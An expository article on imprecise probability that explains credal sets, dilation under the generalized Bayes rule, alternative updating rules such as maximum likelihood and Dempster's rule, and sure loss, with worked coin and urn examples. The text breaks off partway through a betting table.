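# Dilation and generalized Bayesian updating as behavioral tests of imprecise belief

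## Sets of probabilities and how they are conditioned

Imprecise probability is a family of theories that represent a state of belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop it, and statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers now use versions of it when the evidence seems too limited to settle on one number. Most of the methods of ordinary probability still apply, but evidence can change a set in ways it cannot change a single distribution. It may therefore be possible to recognize set-based belief by observing how it responds to evidence.

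### One distribution

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. On the standard Bayesian view such a distribution describes a rational person's beliefs, and learning works by conditioning. Someone who learns B, and nothing more, replaces the old probability of A with

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The formula is undefined if P(B) is zero. For a fair die, a six has probability 1/6 and an even number has probability 1/2, so someone who learns that the roll was even should give a six a probability of (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

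"Even" and "odd" together form a partition, a list of possible findings of which exactly one is true. Each finding is a cell. Under a single distribution, for any partition, the probability of A before the evidence equals the average of its probabilities afterwards, with each cell weighted by its own probability. For the die, half of 1/3 plus half of 0 is 1/6. So if learning B would raise the probability of A, learning that B is false must lower it, as Gong and Meng point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017).

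### What one number leaves out

Suppose you have watched a coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and have every reason to think it fair. Your probability for heads on the next toss is 1/2. Then a stranger hands you a sealed envelope containing a sentence you know nothing about. A Bayesian who reasons from symmetry would also assign probability 1/2 to the sentence being true, because nothing favors truth over falsehood. The two probabilities are the same, even though you have a hundred observations of the coin and no information about the sentence.

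Sets of distributions can represent the difference between the coin and the sentence. Every distribution in the coin's set gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2, while those in the sentence's set together cover every probability from 0 to 1 for the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same comparison using a coin of unknown bias in place of the sentence. It follows the philosopher James Joyce in saying that the two cases have the same balance of evidence but differ in the weight of evidence.

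Defenders of single distributions reply that conditional probabilities capture the difference between a familiar coin and an untested one. One more head barely changes your opinion of the familiar coin, but a first head can change your opinion of the untested one a good deal. This does represent the difference, but it doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the familiar coin today, since both bets have the same expected value. Symmetry is also not always available to justify a single probability. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag. Elga asks how strongly you should believe that the next object will be toothpaste, and it is hard to see what would justify a single number.

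### Credal sets, lower and upper probability

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents one state of belief. The set is convex if any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed if it includes its own boundary. Philosophers often picture it as a committee whose members each hold complete and precise opinions.

If a bent coin's chance of heads lies somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the credal set contains every distribution that gives heads some probability p in that range and tails 1 − p. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Heads has lower probability 0.4 and upper probability 0.7, and tails has 0.3 and 0.6. The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. The width of an event is its upper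 probability minus its lower probability, which is 0.3 for both heads and tails. Heads on the fair coin has width 0, and the sentence in the envelope has width 1.

The width of the interval reflects how little evidence there is in the coin and envelope examples, but conflicting evidence can also make an interval wide. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the interval may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

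An interval also carries less information than the credal set it comes from. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) made urns the standard illustration of the subject. In a common version of one of his examples, an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every member of the credal set gives red 1/3, blue some number b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. Blue and yellow each have the interval [0, 2/3]. Someone who saw only those two intervals could not tell that the probabilities of blue and yellow always add up to 2/3. Several puzzles about updating depend on connections of this kind.

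Not everyone accepts convexity. Suppose one committee member gives two events probability 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both members treat the events as independent. Averaging their opinions gives a probability of 5/18 that both events occur, whereas independence would require 1/4. A convex set can therefore contain members that treat two events as dependent, even when all the opinions it started from treat them as independent. Levi nevertheless argued for convexity, which also simplifies calculation. With finitely many outcomes, one can find lower and upper probabilities by checking only the corners of the set.

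### The generalized Bayes rule

The most widely used way to update a credal set is to condition every member on the evidence and keep all the results. This is the generalized Bayes rule, which some authors call full Bayesian or prior-by-prior updating. In symbols:

lower P(A | B) = the smallest value of P(A and B) / P(B) over all P in the set

upper P(A | B) = the largest value of P(A and B) / P(B) over all P in the set

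When a set of probabilities is conditioned, the numerator and denominator must come from the same member of the set. In the ninety-ball example, suppose someone draws a ball, truthfully reports whether it is yellow, and says "not yellow". Each member assigns probability 1/3 to "red and not yellow" and 1/3 + b to "not yellow", where b is that member's probability of blue. The new probability of red is therefore (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which equals 1 if the urn holds no blue balls and 1/3 if it holds sixty. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the report and is now the interval [1/3, 1].

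For every ratio to exist, every member must give B a probability above zero. For a closed set, this means that the lower probability of B is above zero. Gong and Meng trace this requirement to the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman. "Not yellow" meets it, with a lower probability of 1/3, but "blue" does not, because the member with b = 0 gives blue a probability of zero. One remedy is to drop such members and condition the rest, which Quaeghebeur (2024) calls regular extension in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*.

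Evidence often narrows an interval. Suppose a patient's probability of having a disease lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and a test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. After a positive result the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.97, and after a negative one from about 0.03 to 0.31. In both cases the width falls from 0.6 to about 0.28.

If the interval starts at [0, 1], however, which represents total ignorance, the same test leaves it unchanged. The members that began at 0 and 1 stay there, and the others still fill the space between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. Walley accepted it, regarding an uninformative conclusion as the natural result of an uninformative starting point. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded instead that [0, 1] is never a legitimate state of belief.

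In the urn example, only one of the two possible reports widens the interval for red, since "yellow" would have reduced the probability of red to exactly 0. In some other problems, the interval widens whichever cell of the partition one learns, which statisticians call dilation. How much weight to give dilation depends partly on the update rule, and the generalized Bayes rule has alternatives. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, a 2025 paper on repeated updating, argues that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of an imprecise model.

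### Choosing with a set

With one distribution, an option has one expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With a set of distributions, it has a range of expected values, so choosing between options requires a further rule. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by maximin over a closed, convex set of distributions, and that the preferences determine this set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all options. The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

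Ellsberg's urn shows what the rule does. Each of these bets pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A maximin agent prefers bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Many people have the same preferences, but maximizing expected value under a single distribution cannot produce them. Preferring I to II would require red to be more probable than blue, while preferring IV to III would require blue or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, and hence blue to be more probable than red. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg stressed that the behavior is deliberate and orderly, even though one cannot infer probabilities from it.

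Ambiguity aversion does not by itself show that people hold sets of probabilities. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet may have rigged it. Such suspicion can produce Ellsberg's pattern even in a person who holds a single distribution. Some experiments also find that the pattern is less common than you would expect from its fame.

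*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This is weak evidence about how the models represent belief. Ellsberg's urns are a textbook example, so a model could have learned the usual answer from its training text. A preference for the known urn when red wins is also consistent with a single distribution that gives red a probability below one half in the other urn. The preference is inconsistent with any one distribution only if it persists when black wins.

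Maximin also has problems. Elga describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias: one loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has a worst expected value of −10, so someone who applies maximin to one bet at a time refuses both and gives up the certain gain of 5 from taking them together. Applying maximin to the pair avoids this mistake. Whether to evaluate single choices or whole plans becomes a pressing question when evidence arrives between choices.

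### What an interval can mean

Suppose someone puts the probability of rain tomorrow at "0.3 to 0.6". If these are lower and upper probabilities, they are the bounds of a credal set, and nothing in the set makes 0.45 more credible than 0.31. A 95% confidence interval comes from a statistical method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so it describes the method's reliability rather than anyone's degree of belief. The numbers could also be a 90% range under a second-order distribution, which is a single probability distribution over candidate probabilities. This distribution gives the candidates weights, and for a one-off bet the weights average out to one number. For example, someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible chance of a coin landing heads, from 0 to 1, has a central 90% range of 0.05 to 0.95 but still values a single bet on the coin as if it were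 fair. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) gives a reason to prefer sets for representing ignorance, which is that weights always assume something beyond which candidates are plausible and which are not. The two representations can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds both from identical predictions, weighting the predictions equally to get the distribution and taking bounds around them to get the set.

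*Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) takes up Levi's distinction between two reasons why a person might answer with a range instead of a single probability. The person may have a precise belief but have poor access to it or no time to work it out. For example, if asked to say within five seconds how likely it is that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give exactly 425 heads, most of us would offer a rough bound. Alternatively, the belief itself may be indeterminate, so that no amount of time or introspection would produce a single number.

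Some artificial systems have a credal set by design. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains several small add-on modules for one fixed language model and treats the spread of their predictions as a credal set. An ordinary language model asked for a lower and an upper probability outputs only two numbers as text. If a system reports intervals, can the way they change with evidence show what kind of belief underlies them?

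## How evidence can widen a set whatever it says

A partition dilates an event if the event's interval becomes wider, and contains the old interval, whichever cell one learns. Most theorems on the subject concern a slightly stronger version in which both ends of the interval must move outward. In symbols, every cell B of the partition must satisfy

lower P(A | B) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A | B).

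In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler trace the idea of dilation to Levi and Seidenfeld, who noticed it while thinking about I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on free information. Seidenfeld and Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in 1993.

In the ninety-ball urn, only one of the two reports widened the interval for red, so nobody could know in advance that the report would widen it. When a partition dilates an event, every possible report widens the interval, so you know before you look that your interval will widen.

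### The coin-and-proposition problem

Someone tosses a fair coin where you can't see it. Your evidence puts the probability of X, a proposition unrelated to the coin, between 0.2 and 0.8. A truthful informant knows how the coin landed and whether X is true, but tells you only "match" if "the coin landed heads" and X have the same truth value, or "differ" if they don't. How probable is heads after the report?

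Each member of your credal set gives X some probability q between 0.2 and 0.8. Because the coin is fair and independent of X, that member divides its probability among four cases:

| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Tails | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

"Match" covers heads with X true and tails with X false. Its probability is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 for every q, so all the members agree about how likely the report is. Conditioning then gives

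P(heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q

P(heads | differ) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q.

As q ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so does 1 − q. The probability of heads was exactly 0.5 before the report, and afterwards it ranges over [0.2, 0.8], whichever word the informant used.

Three members of the set show how this comes about:

| Probability of X (q) | Heads before | Heads after "match" | Heads after "differ" |
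|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In every row, the old probability is the average of the possible new ones. The member that sets the lower bound after "match" sets the upper bound after "differ". Each member taken alone shows ordinary Bayesian learning, and dilation appears only in the bounds.

Learning "match" or "differ" makes the probability of heads, which was precise, as imprecise as that of X. If X has the interval [l, u], heads moves to [l, u] after "match" and to [1 − u, 1 − l] after "differ", and both have width u − l. The interval for X doesn't change, since P(X | match) is also q.

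If you know that q is 0.5, neither report changes anything. If you know that it is 0.3, the probability of heads moves to 0.3 or 0.7 but remains a single number. If the proposition has the interval [0.6, 0.8], heads goes to [0.6, 0.8] after "match" and to [0.2, 0.4] after "differ". Both intervals are wider than before, but neither contains 0.5, so each report has still favored one side of the coin, as evidence should. For heads to dilate with both ends moving outward, 0.5 must lie strictly between l and u. An experimenter who recorded only widths would confuse these two kinds of widening.

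Dilation can also arise when only the dependence between two events is unknown. In an example that Pedersen and Wheeler take from Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the way they make the second toss may depend on the result of the first, and you know nothing about the direction or strength of the dependence. Each toss on its own has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability b that both land heads could be anything from 0 to 1/2. If you learn that the second toss was heads, the probability that the first was heads becomes b/(1/2) = 2b. If you learn that the second was tails, it becomes 1 − 2b. Both range over the whole of [0, 1]. The tosses are certain to match if b = 1/2 and certain to differ if b = 0, so after either result your set includes both certainty that the first toss was heads and certainty that it was tails.

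### When it happens

What matters is whether the members disagree about which way the evidence points. For one distribution, the ratio

S = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

equals 1 if A and B are independent, exceeds 1 if B makes A more probable, and falls below 1 if B makes A less probable. For heads and "match", S is (q/2)/(1/4) = 2q, which runs from 0.4 to 1.6.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that if a partition strictly dilates A, then for every cell B, the members of the set that produce the new lower probability have S below 1, and those that produce the new upper probability have S above 1. If the set is closed and convex, some member must then make A and B independent, because S changes continuously across the weighted averages of a member of the first kind and one of the second. In the running example, that member has q = 0.5.

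An independent member is necessary for dilation but not sufficient. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also showed that the partition dilates A if, for every cell, some member that gives A its old lower probability has S below 1 and some member that gives A its old upper probability has S above 1. When A starts with an exact probability, as heads does, every member gives A that probability. The partition then dilates A exactly when each cell raises A's probability under some members and lowers it under others.

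It follows that evidence can't dilate an event if every member of the credal set treats the two as independent. Pedersen and Wheeler rely heavily on this. In each of the best-known examples of dilation, the credal set leaves open some connection between the event and the evidence, even though the two seem entirely unrelated.

Events that start with an interval are harder to characterize. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition that they believed to be both necessary and sufficient: for each cell, the members whose new probability for A lies close to the new lower bound all have S below 1, and those close to the new upper bound all have S above 1. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found a set that satisfies the condition without dilating. It consists of two distributions over four outcomes, together with all their averages, and it gives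 these intervals for an event A:

| | Interval for A | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | [0.25, 0.63] | 0.38 |
| After the first cell | [0.27, 0.83] | 0.56 |
| After the other cell | [0.06, 0.92] | 0.87 |

The interval widens in both cells, but after the first cell its lower bound rises from 0.25 to 0.27, so the new interval no longer contains the old one. The proposed condition does not detect this because S compares each member's new opinion with its own old one, and the two lower bounds come from different members. The member now at 0.27 began at 0.63.

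After Nielsen and Stewart sent them the example, Pedersen and Wheeler accepted it and repaired the condition in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019). The repaired ratio replaces the member's own P(A) with the whole set's lower or upper probability for A. The new condition is correct, but it comes close to restating the definition, since it requires the members near the new lower bound to lie below the old one. The example also shows that dilation can run in one direction only, because learning whether A is true dilates the first cell even though learning whether the first cell is true does not dilate A.

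Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measured the amount of dilation by the smallest increase in width across the cells of the partition, which is 0.6 in the running example. A positive value does not guarantee dilation, since the measure is about 0.19 in Nielsen and Stewart's example, where no dilation occurs. Herron and colleagues also studied several families of credal sets that statisticians use to check how much a conclusion depends on the prior. They found that the amount of dilation in these families depends on how far certain key members of the set are from treating the event and the evidence as independent.

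They also showed that dilation can persist as data accumulate if the question itself changes with the data. Suppose you are estimating the mean of a normal distribution from n observations. Before the data arrive, a standard 95% confidence interval has probability 0.95 of covering the mean, whatever you believe about the mean. Let the credal set contain every mixture of one baseline prior, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. Whatever the data, some member will have put its ε on a value just outside the resulting interval, and another will have put it on the value at the center. As n grows, the data increasingly favor such a concentrated guess over the spread-out baseline, so the first member's probability that the interval covers the mean falls toward 0 and the other's rises toward 1. Intervals that shrink a little more slowly, in proportion to √(log n / n) instead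 of 1/√n, avoid the problem.

### Width of one event and spread of the whole set

Dilation concerns a single event, whereas distention concerns whether evidence moves the members of a credal set further apart overall. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The diameter of a credal set is the largest distance between any two of its members. A partition distends the set if the diameter grows whichever cell one learns.

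The coin-and-proposition problem produces dilation without distention. Before the report, the members with q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 differ most about X, to which they give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the diameter is 0.6. After either report they differ by 0.6 about heads as well as X, and by no more than that about anything else, so the diameter is still 0.6. Stewart and Nielsen work the same case with 0.1 and 0.9, where the diameter stays at 0.8. The members come to disagree about heads only because the report ties the coin to X, which they already disagreed about.

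Distention can also occur without dilation. Stewart and Nielsen give two distributions over four outcomes, (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), which are 0.1 apart. Learning that one of the first two outcomes occurred increases the distance to about 0.17, and learning that one of the last two occurred increases it to about 0.11. No partition of the four outcomes dilates any event. In another example, both effects occur together, so neither implies the other or rules it out.

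Writers on dilation, including Herron and colleagues, have often presented it as the short-run contrast to a 1962 result by the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. They proved that, under mild conditions, two Bayesians who see the same evidence can expect their opinions to merge in the long run. But Blackwell and Dubins measured agreement by total variation distance, which dilation need not increase. Stewart and Nielsen conclude that some of the attention paid to dilation is "stolen valor". They add that dilation looks less strange if we read the set as a group of people. Two people who agree that a coin is fair but disagree about X will naturally disagree about the coin when they learn that it matched X. But the claim that one person should hold both opinions at once needs defending.

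### The case against dilating

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that problems of this kind refute imprecise probability. His version starts from complete ignorance about the proposition, but the same reasoning applies to the interval [0.2, 0.8]. You know that the coin is fair, so heads has probability 0.5 before the report. "Match" seems to be no evidence about how the coin landed, because you have so little idea whether X is true, so heads should stay at 0.5. "Match" is also no evidence about X, because a fair coin was as likely to match a truth as a falsehood. But once you know that heads and X have the same truth value, you must give them the same probability. It seems to follow that X had probability 0.5 all along and that the interval was a mistake.

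White also appeals to reflection, the principle that you should adopt now any opinion you know you will hold later, provided you will then be better informed and still rational. Before the informant speaks, you know that your interval for heads will be [0.2, 0.8]. Reflection then requires you to hold that interval now. But you also know that the coin is fair, and a known chance of 0.5 seems to require a probability of 0.5.

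Joyce argues that "match" is relevant to the coin. To someone who gives X a probability of 0.8, "match" is good evidence for heads, and to someone who gives it 0.2, it is equally good evidence for tails. A person whose evidence favors neither opinion has learned something relevant but doesn't know which outcome it supports. Keeping the probability of heads at exactly 0.5 treats the coin and the report as independent, which only the member of the set with q = 0.5 does. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Joyce holds that defenders of imprecise probability have no justification for singling out that member.

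Under the generalized Bayes rule, Joyce's position is the stronger one.

 

The argument from reflection also has an answer. Although your interval for heads will be the same after either report, you will hold a different credal set depending on which report you get. Every member gives heads the same probability as X after "match", and the same probability as the negation of X after "differ". You don't know which set you will hold, so there is no single future opinion for you to adopt now. Each member satisfies reflection on its own, because its current probability of 0.5 for heads is the average of its two possible future probabilities.

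Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. A finding that leaves an event's probability unchanged is independent of the event under a single distribution, but with a set of distributions, a finding can leave the event's lower and upper probabilities unchanged even though the two are dependent under some distributions in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler call such a finding epistemically irrelevant to the event. They imagine two tosses of a thick coin that lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer calls each edge "black" or "white" for unknown reasons. The probability that the announcer calls one toss black lies between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the announcer called the other, but the two calls may be dependent.

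Pedersen and Wheeler use this distinction to let a believer agree with Joyce that the report and the coin are dependent, and with White that heads should stay at 0.5. But if every member of the set gives 0.5 to heads, to "match", and to heads given "match", then by Bayes' theorem every member also gives 0.5 to "match" given heads. Pedersen and Wheeler want that last probability to stay wide, because learning that the coin landed heads leaves you as unsure of a match as you are of X. They acknowledge that they need a different construction for each direction, so their believer is not applying the generalized Bayes rule to one fixed set.

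Their other argument is a betting game. You guess how your fair coin landed, your opponent has a coin of fixed but unknown bias, and bets count only when the two coins match. If you choose each guess by flipping another fair coin, your expected gain is zero whatever the bias, so you lose nothing by acting as if heads still had probability 0.5. But someone whose beliefs have dilated can make the same random guesses, and maximin recommends them because they guarantee an expected value of zero under every member of the set. The safety of random guessing therefore doesn't settle what the guesser should believe.

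### Free information

According to Good's principle, you should never turn down free information that bears on a decision. This is a theorem for anyone who maximizes expected value under a single distribution. With the information, you can pick the best option for each possible result, and the expected value of choosing this way is at least as high as that of any one option chosen in advance.

Dilation can break the principle. Pedersen and Wheeler give an example in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* that also works in the running problem. You must either accept a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, or pay 0.50 to avoid it. Without a report, the bet is worth 0 under every member of the set, so you accept it. After either report, its expected value ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. If you follow maximin, you compare −0.6 with −0.5 and pay. Since you can foresee this, you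 would pay up to 0.50 not to hear the report. You are also dynamically inconsistent, because you abandon the plan that looked best beforehand, which was to accept the bet whatever the informant said.

The problem may be maximin. Levi favored E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. After the report, the bet is best according to members that give heads a probability above 0.25, and paying is best according to those that give it less, so the agent may do either. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that this rule sometimes permits an agent to refuse free information but never requires the agent to do so, and that adding a suitable tie-breaking rule restores Good's principle. Seidenfeld also rejects maximin and accepts dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that Good's principle binds every rational agent, since its proof assumes that the agent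 maximizes expected value and can be sure of its future preferences and beliefs. Whether an agent pays to avoid a report therefore depends on both its beliefs and its decision rule.

### Believers who refuse to dilate

Some theories keep intervals but avoid dilation. The philosopher Henry Kyburg held that one should always use the most precise estimate available, so the probability of heads stays at 0.5 after the report. This conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. In a 2014 article, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele examined two other ways to avoid dilation, changing the update rule and admitting only credal sets that cannot dilate. The second would exclude a great many sets, because a fair coin and a truthful informant are enough to produce dilation whenever the interval for an event has 0.5 in its interior.

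For a behavioral test, this means that a believer with a set may give the same answer about heads as a believer with a single distribution:

| Believer | X | Heads after "match" | Heads after "differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set, generalized Bayes rule | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.8] |
| Set, keeps the known chance | [0.2, 0.8] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single distribution, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
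| Single distribution, q = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Someone who answers 0.5 after both reports may have a precise opinion about X, or may have an imprecise one and agree with White or Kyburg about the coin, so a failure to widen is weak evidence against set-based belief. Asking about X too helps to separate the two cases, as does testing the person on Walley's pair of tosses. Pedersen and Wheeler consider dilation reasonable there because nothing is known about how the second toss depends on the first. Someone with imprecise beliefs who agrees with them would widen the interval for the tosses but not in the coin-and-proposition problem.

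## Maximum-likelihood updating and its relatives

The generalized Bayes rule keeps every member of the credal set, even those that assigned the evidence a low probability. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members that assigned it the highest probability, then conditions them in the usual way. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed this rule for sets of distributions in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993).

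Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, imagines an investor who consults three forecasters about the economy. News of rising unemployment then rules out growth.

| Forecaster | Grow | Hold steady | Shrink | Probability of "no growth" | "Shrink" given "no growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 11/12 | 7/11 |

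Generalized Bayes assigns "shrink" the probability interval [0.20, 0.64]. Maximum likelihood keeps only the third forecaster and assigns it 0.64. Kovach objects to both results. Under generalized Bayes, forecaster 1 still counts as much as forecaster 3, although forecaster 1 thought growth more likely than not. Under maximum likelihood, forecaster 2 is dropped despite having given the news a probability of 5/6.

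Under maximum-likelihood updating, the order of the evidence also matters, which Kovach calls a primacy effect. In the earlier example, the disease has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and the test is right 90% of the time. A positive result eliminates every prior except 0.8. If a second, independent test is negative, the two results cancel and the probability returns to 0.8. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.2. If both results arrive together, every prior gives them the same probability, so none is discarded and the interval stays at [0.2, 0.8]. Generalized Bayes gives [0.2, 0.8] in all three cases.

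### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

Two older rules work directly on lower and upper probabilities. Dempster's rule, from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, is

upper P(A | B) = upper P(A and B) / upper P(B)

lower P(A | B) = 1 − upper P(not A | B).

The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, uses lower probabilities instead:

lower P(A | B) = lower P(A and B) / lower P(B)

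upper P(A | B) = 1 − lower P(not A | B).

*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) lists both alongside generalized Bayes as the classical ways to update a credal set. Unlike in generalized Bayes, the numerator and denominator can come from different members of the set.

In the ninety-ball urn, thirty balls are red and sixty are blue or yellow, so you can picture the draw in two stages. The first stage selects the group "red" with probability 1/3 or the group "blue or yellow" with probability 2/3, and the second selects a color within that group by an unknown process. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, explain Dempster's rule with a process of this kind. If you learn that the ball is not yellow, Dempster's rule keeps every group that still contains a possible color and removes yellow, which leaves red with probability 1/3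 and blue with probability 2/3. The geometric rule keeps only groups that lie wholly within the evidence, in this case just "red", so red becomes certain. Generalized Bayes gives red the interval [1/3, 1], which includes both answers.

Maximum likelihood agrees here with Dempster's rule. The member with sixty blue balls gave "not yellow" a probability of 1, more than any other member did, and conditioning it gives red a probability of 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the two rules always agree if the credal set is the core of a convex capacity. A capacity assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and never assigns a larger event a smaller number, but the numbers need not add up as probabilities do. It is convex if, for any events S and T, the sum of the numbers for S and T is at most the sum of the numbers for "S or T" and "S and T". Its core is the set of all distributions that give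 each event at least its number. This condition therefore requires the credal set's lower probabilities to be convex and the set to contain every distribution consistent with them.

The urn can also be used to test which rule a person follows. Suppose someone who has heard "not yellow" can win a prize by naming the color. A maximin agent who uses generalized Bayes names red, because its lower probability is 1/3 and that of blue is 0. One who uses maximum likelihood names blue, which then has a probability of 2/3. Horie (2016), in *Bayesian Updating for Complementarily Additive Beliefs under Ambiguity*, reports that in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in 2000, almost two-thirds of the behavior fitted generalized Bayes better than maximum likelihood. In a 2012 experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, more than 80% of the ambiguity-averse subjects' choices were consistent with generalized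 Bayes. In 2021, Kathleen Ngangoué found a sizable minority who followed maximum likelihood.

### Why the coin must be biased

In the coin-and-proposition problem with a fair coin, every prior in the set gives "match" a probability of 1/2. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore discards none of them, and the denominator in every formula is 1/2. All four rules widen the probability of heads from 0.5 to [0.2, 0.8] after either report, so someone who widens the interval in this problem could be using any of them.

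Now let the coin land heads with probability 0.6, and keep it independent of X. A member that gives X probability q divides its probability as follows:

| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6q | 0.6(1 − q) |
| Tails | 0.4q | 0.4(1 − q) |

The probability of "match" is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which runs from 0.44 to 0.56, so the members no longer agree about how likely the report is. Conditioning gives

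P(heads | match) = 0.6q / (0.4 + 0.2q).

The posterior probability after "match" is 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, for q = 0.2 and 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, for q = 0.8. Generalized Bayes keeps the whole range from 0.27 to 0.86. Maximum likelihood keeps only q = 0.8, the value that makes "match" most probable, and so gives 0.86.

For "differ", the probability of the report is 0.6 − 0.2q and

P(heads | differ) = 0.6(1 − q) / (0.6 − 0.2q).

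The best predictor is now q = 0.2, which also gives 0.48/0.56. Because heads is more likely than tails, "match" is most probable for someone who thinks X is true, and "differ" is most probable for someone who thinks X is false. Each of them takes that report as evidence for heads.

Dempster's rule uses the largest probabilities, which are 0.48 for heads with "match", 0.32 for tails with "match", and 0.56 for "match" overall. The probability of heads given "match" then has an upper bound of 0.48/0.56 and a lower bound of 1 − 0.32/0.56. The geometric rule uses the smallest probabilities, which gives a lower bound of 0.12/0.44 and an upper bound of 1 − 0.08/0.44.

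| Rule | Heads before | Heads after "match" | Heads after "differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0.6 | [0.27, 0.86] | [0.27, 0.86] |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.6 | [0.43, 0.86] | [0.43, 0.86] |
| Geometric rule | 0.6 | [0.27, 0.82] | [0.27, 0.82] |

Maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule give different results here because this set is not the core of a convex capacity. The lower probabilities of heads (0.6) and "match" (0.44) sum to 1.04, so convexity would require those of "heads or match" (0.68) and "heads and match" (0.12) to sum to at least 1.04, but they sum to 0.80. This happens because the independence assumption excludes many distributions that respect all the lower probabilities.

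*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) treats the same structure as a signal of unknown reliability about an event of known probability. If that probability is 1/2, the updating rules give the same result. If it is above 1/2, maximum likelihood gives a single probability for the event after each signal.

### Sure loss

Under maximum likelihood, the probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.86 whichever report arrives. A single distribution cannot do this, because its old probability must be the average of its possible new ones. Statisticians call it sure loss when every cell of a partition moves an event's whole probability interval above the old one, or every cell moves it below, because a bookmaker can exploit the change.

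Before the report, the bookmaker offers you a ticket for 0.35 that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. You value it at 0.40, so you buy it. After the report, whatever it is, the bookmaker offers you a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. You now value it at 0.86, so you buy it too.

| | Tails ticket | Heads ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | −0.35 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
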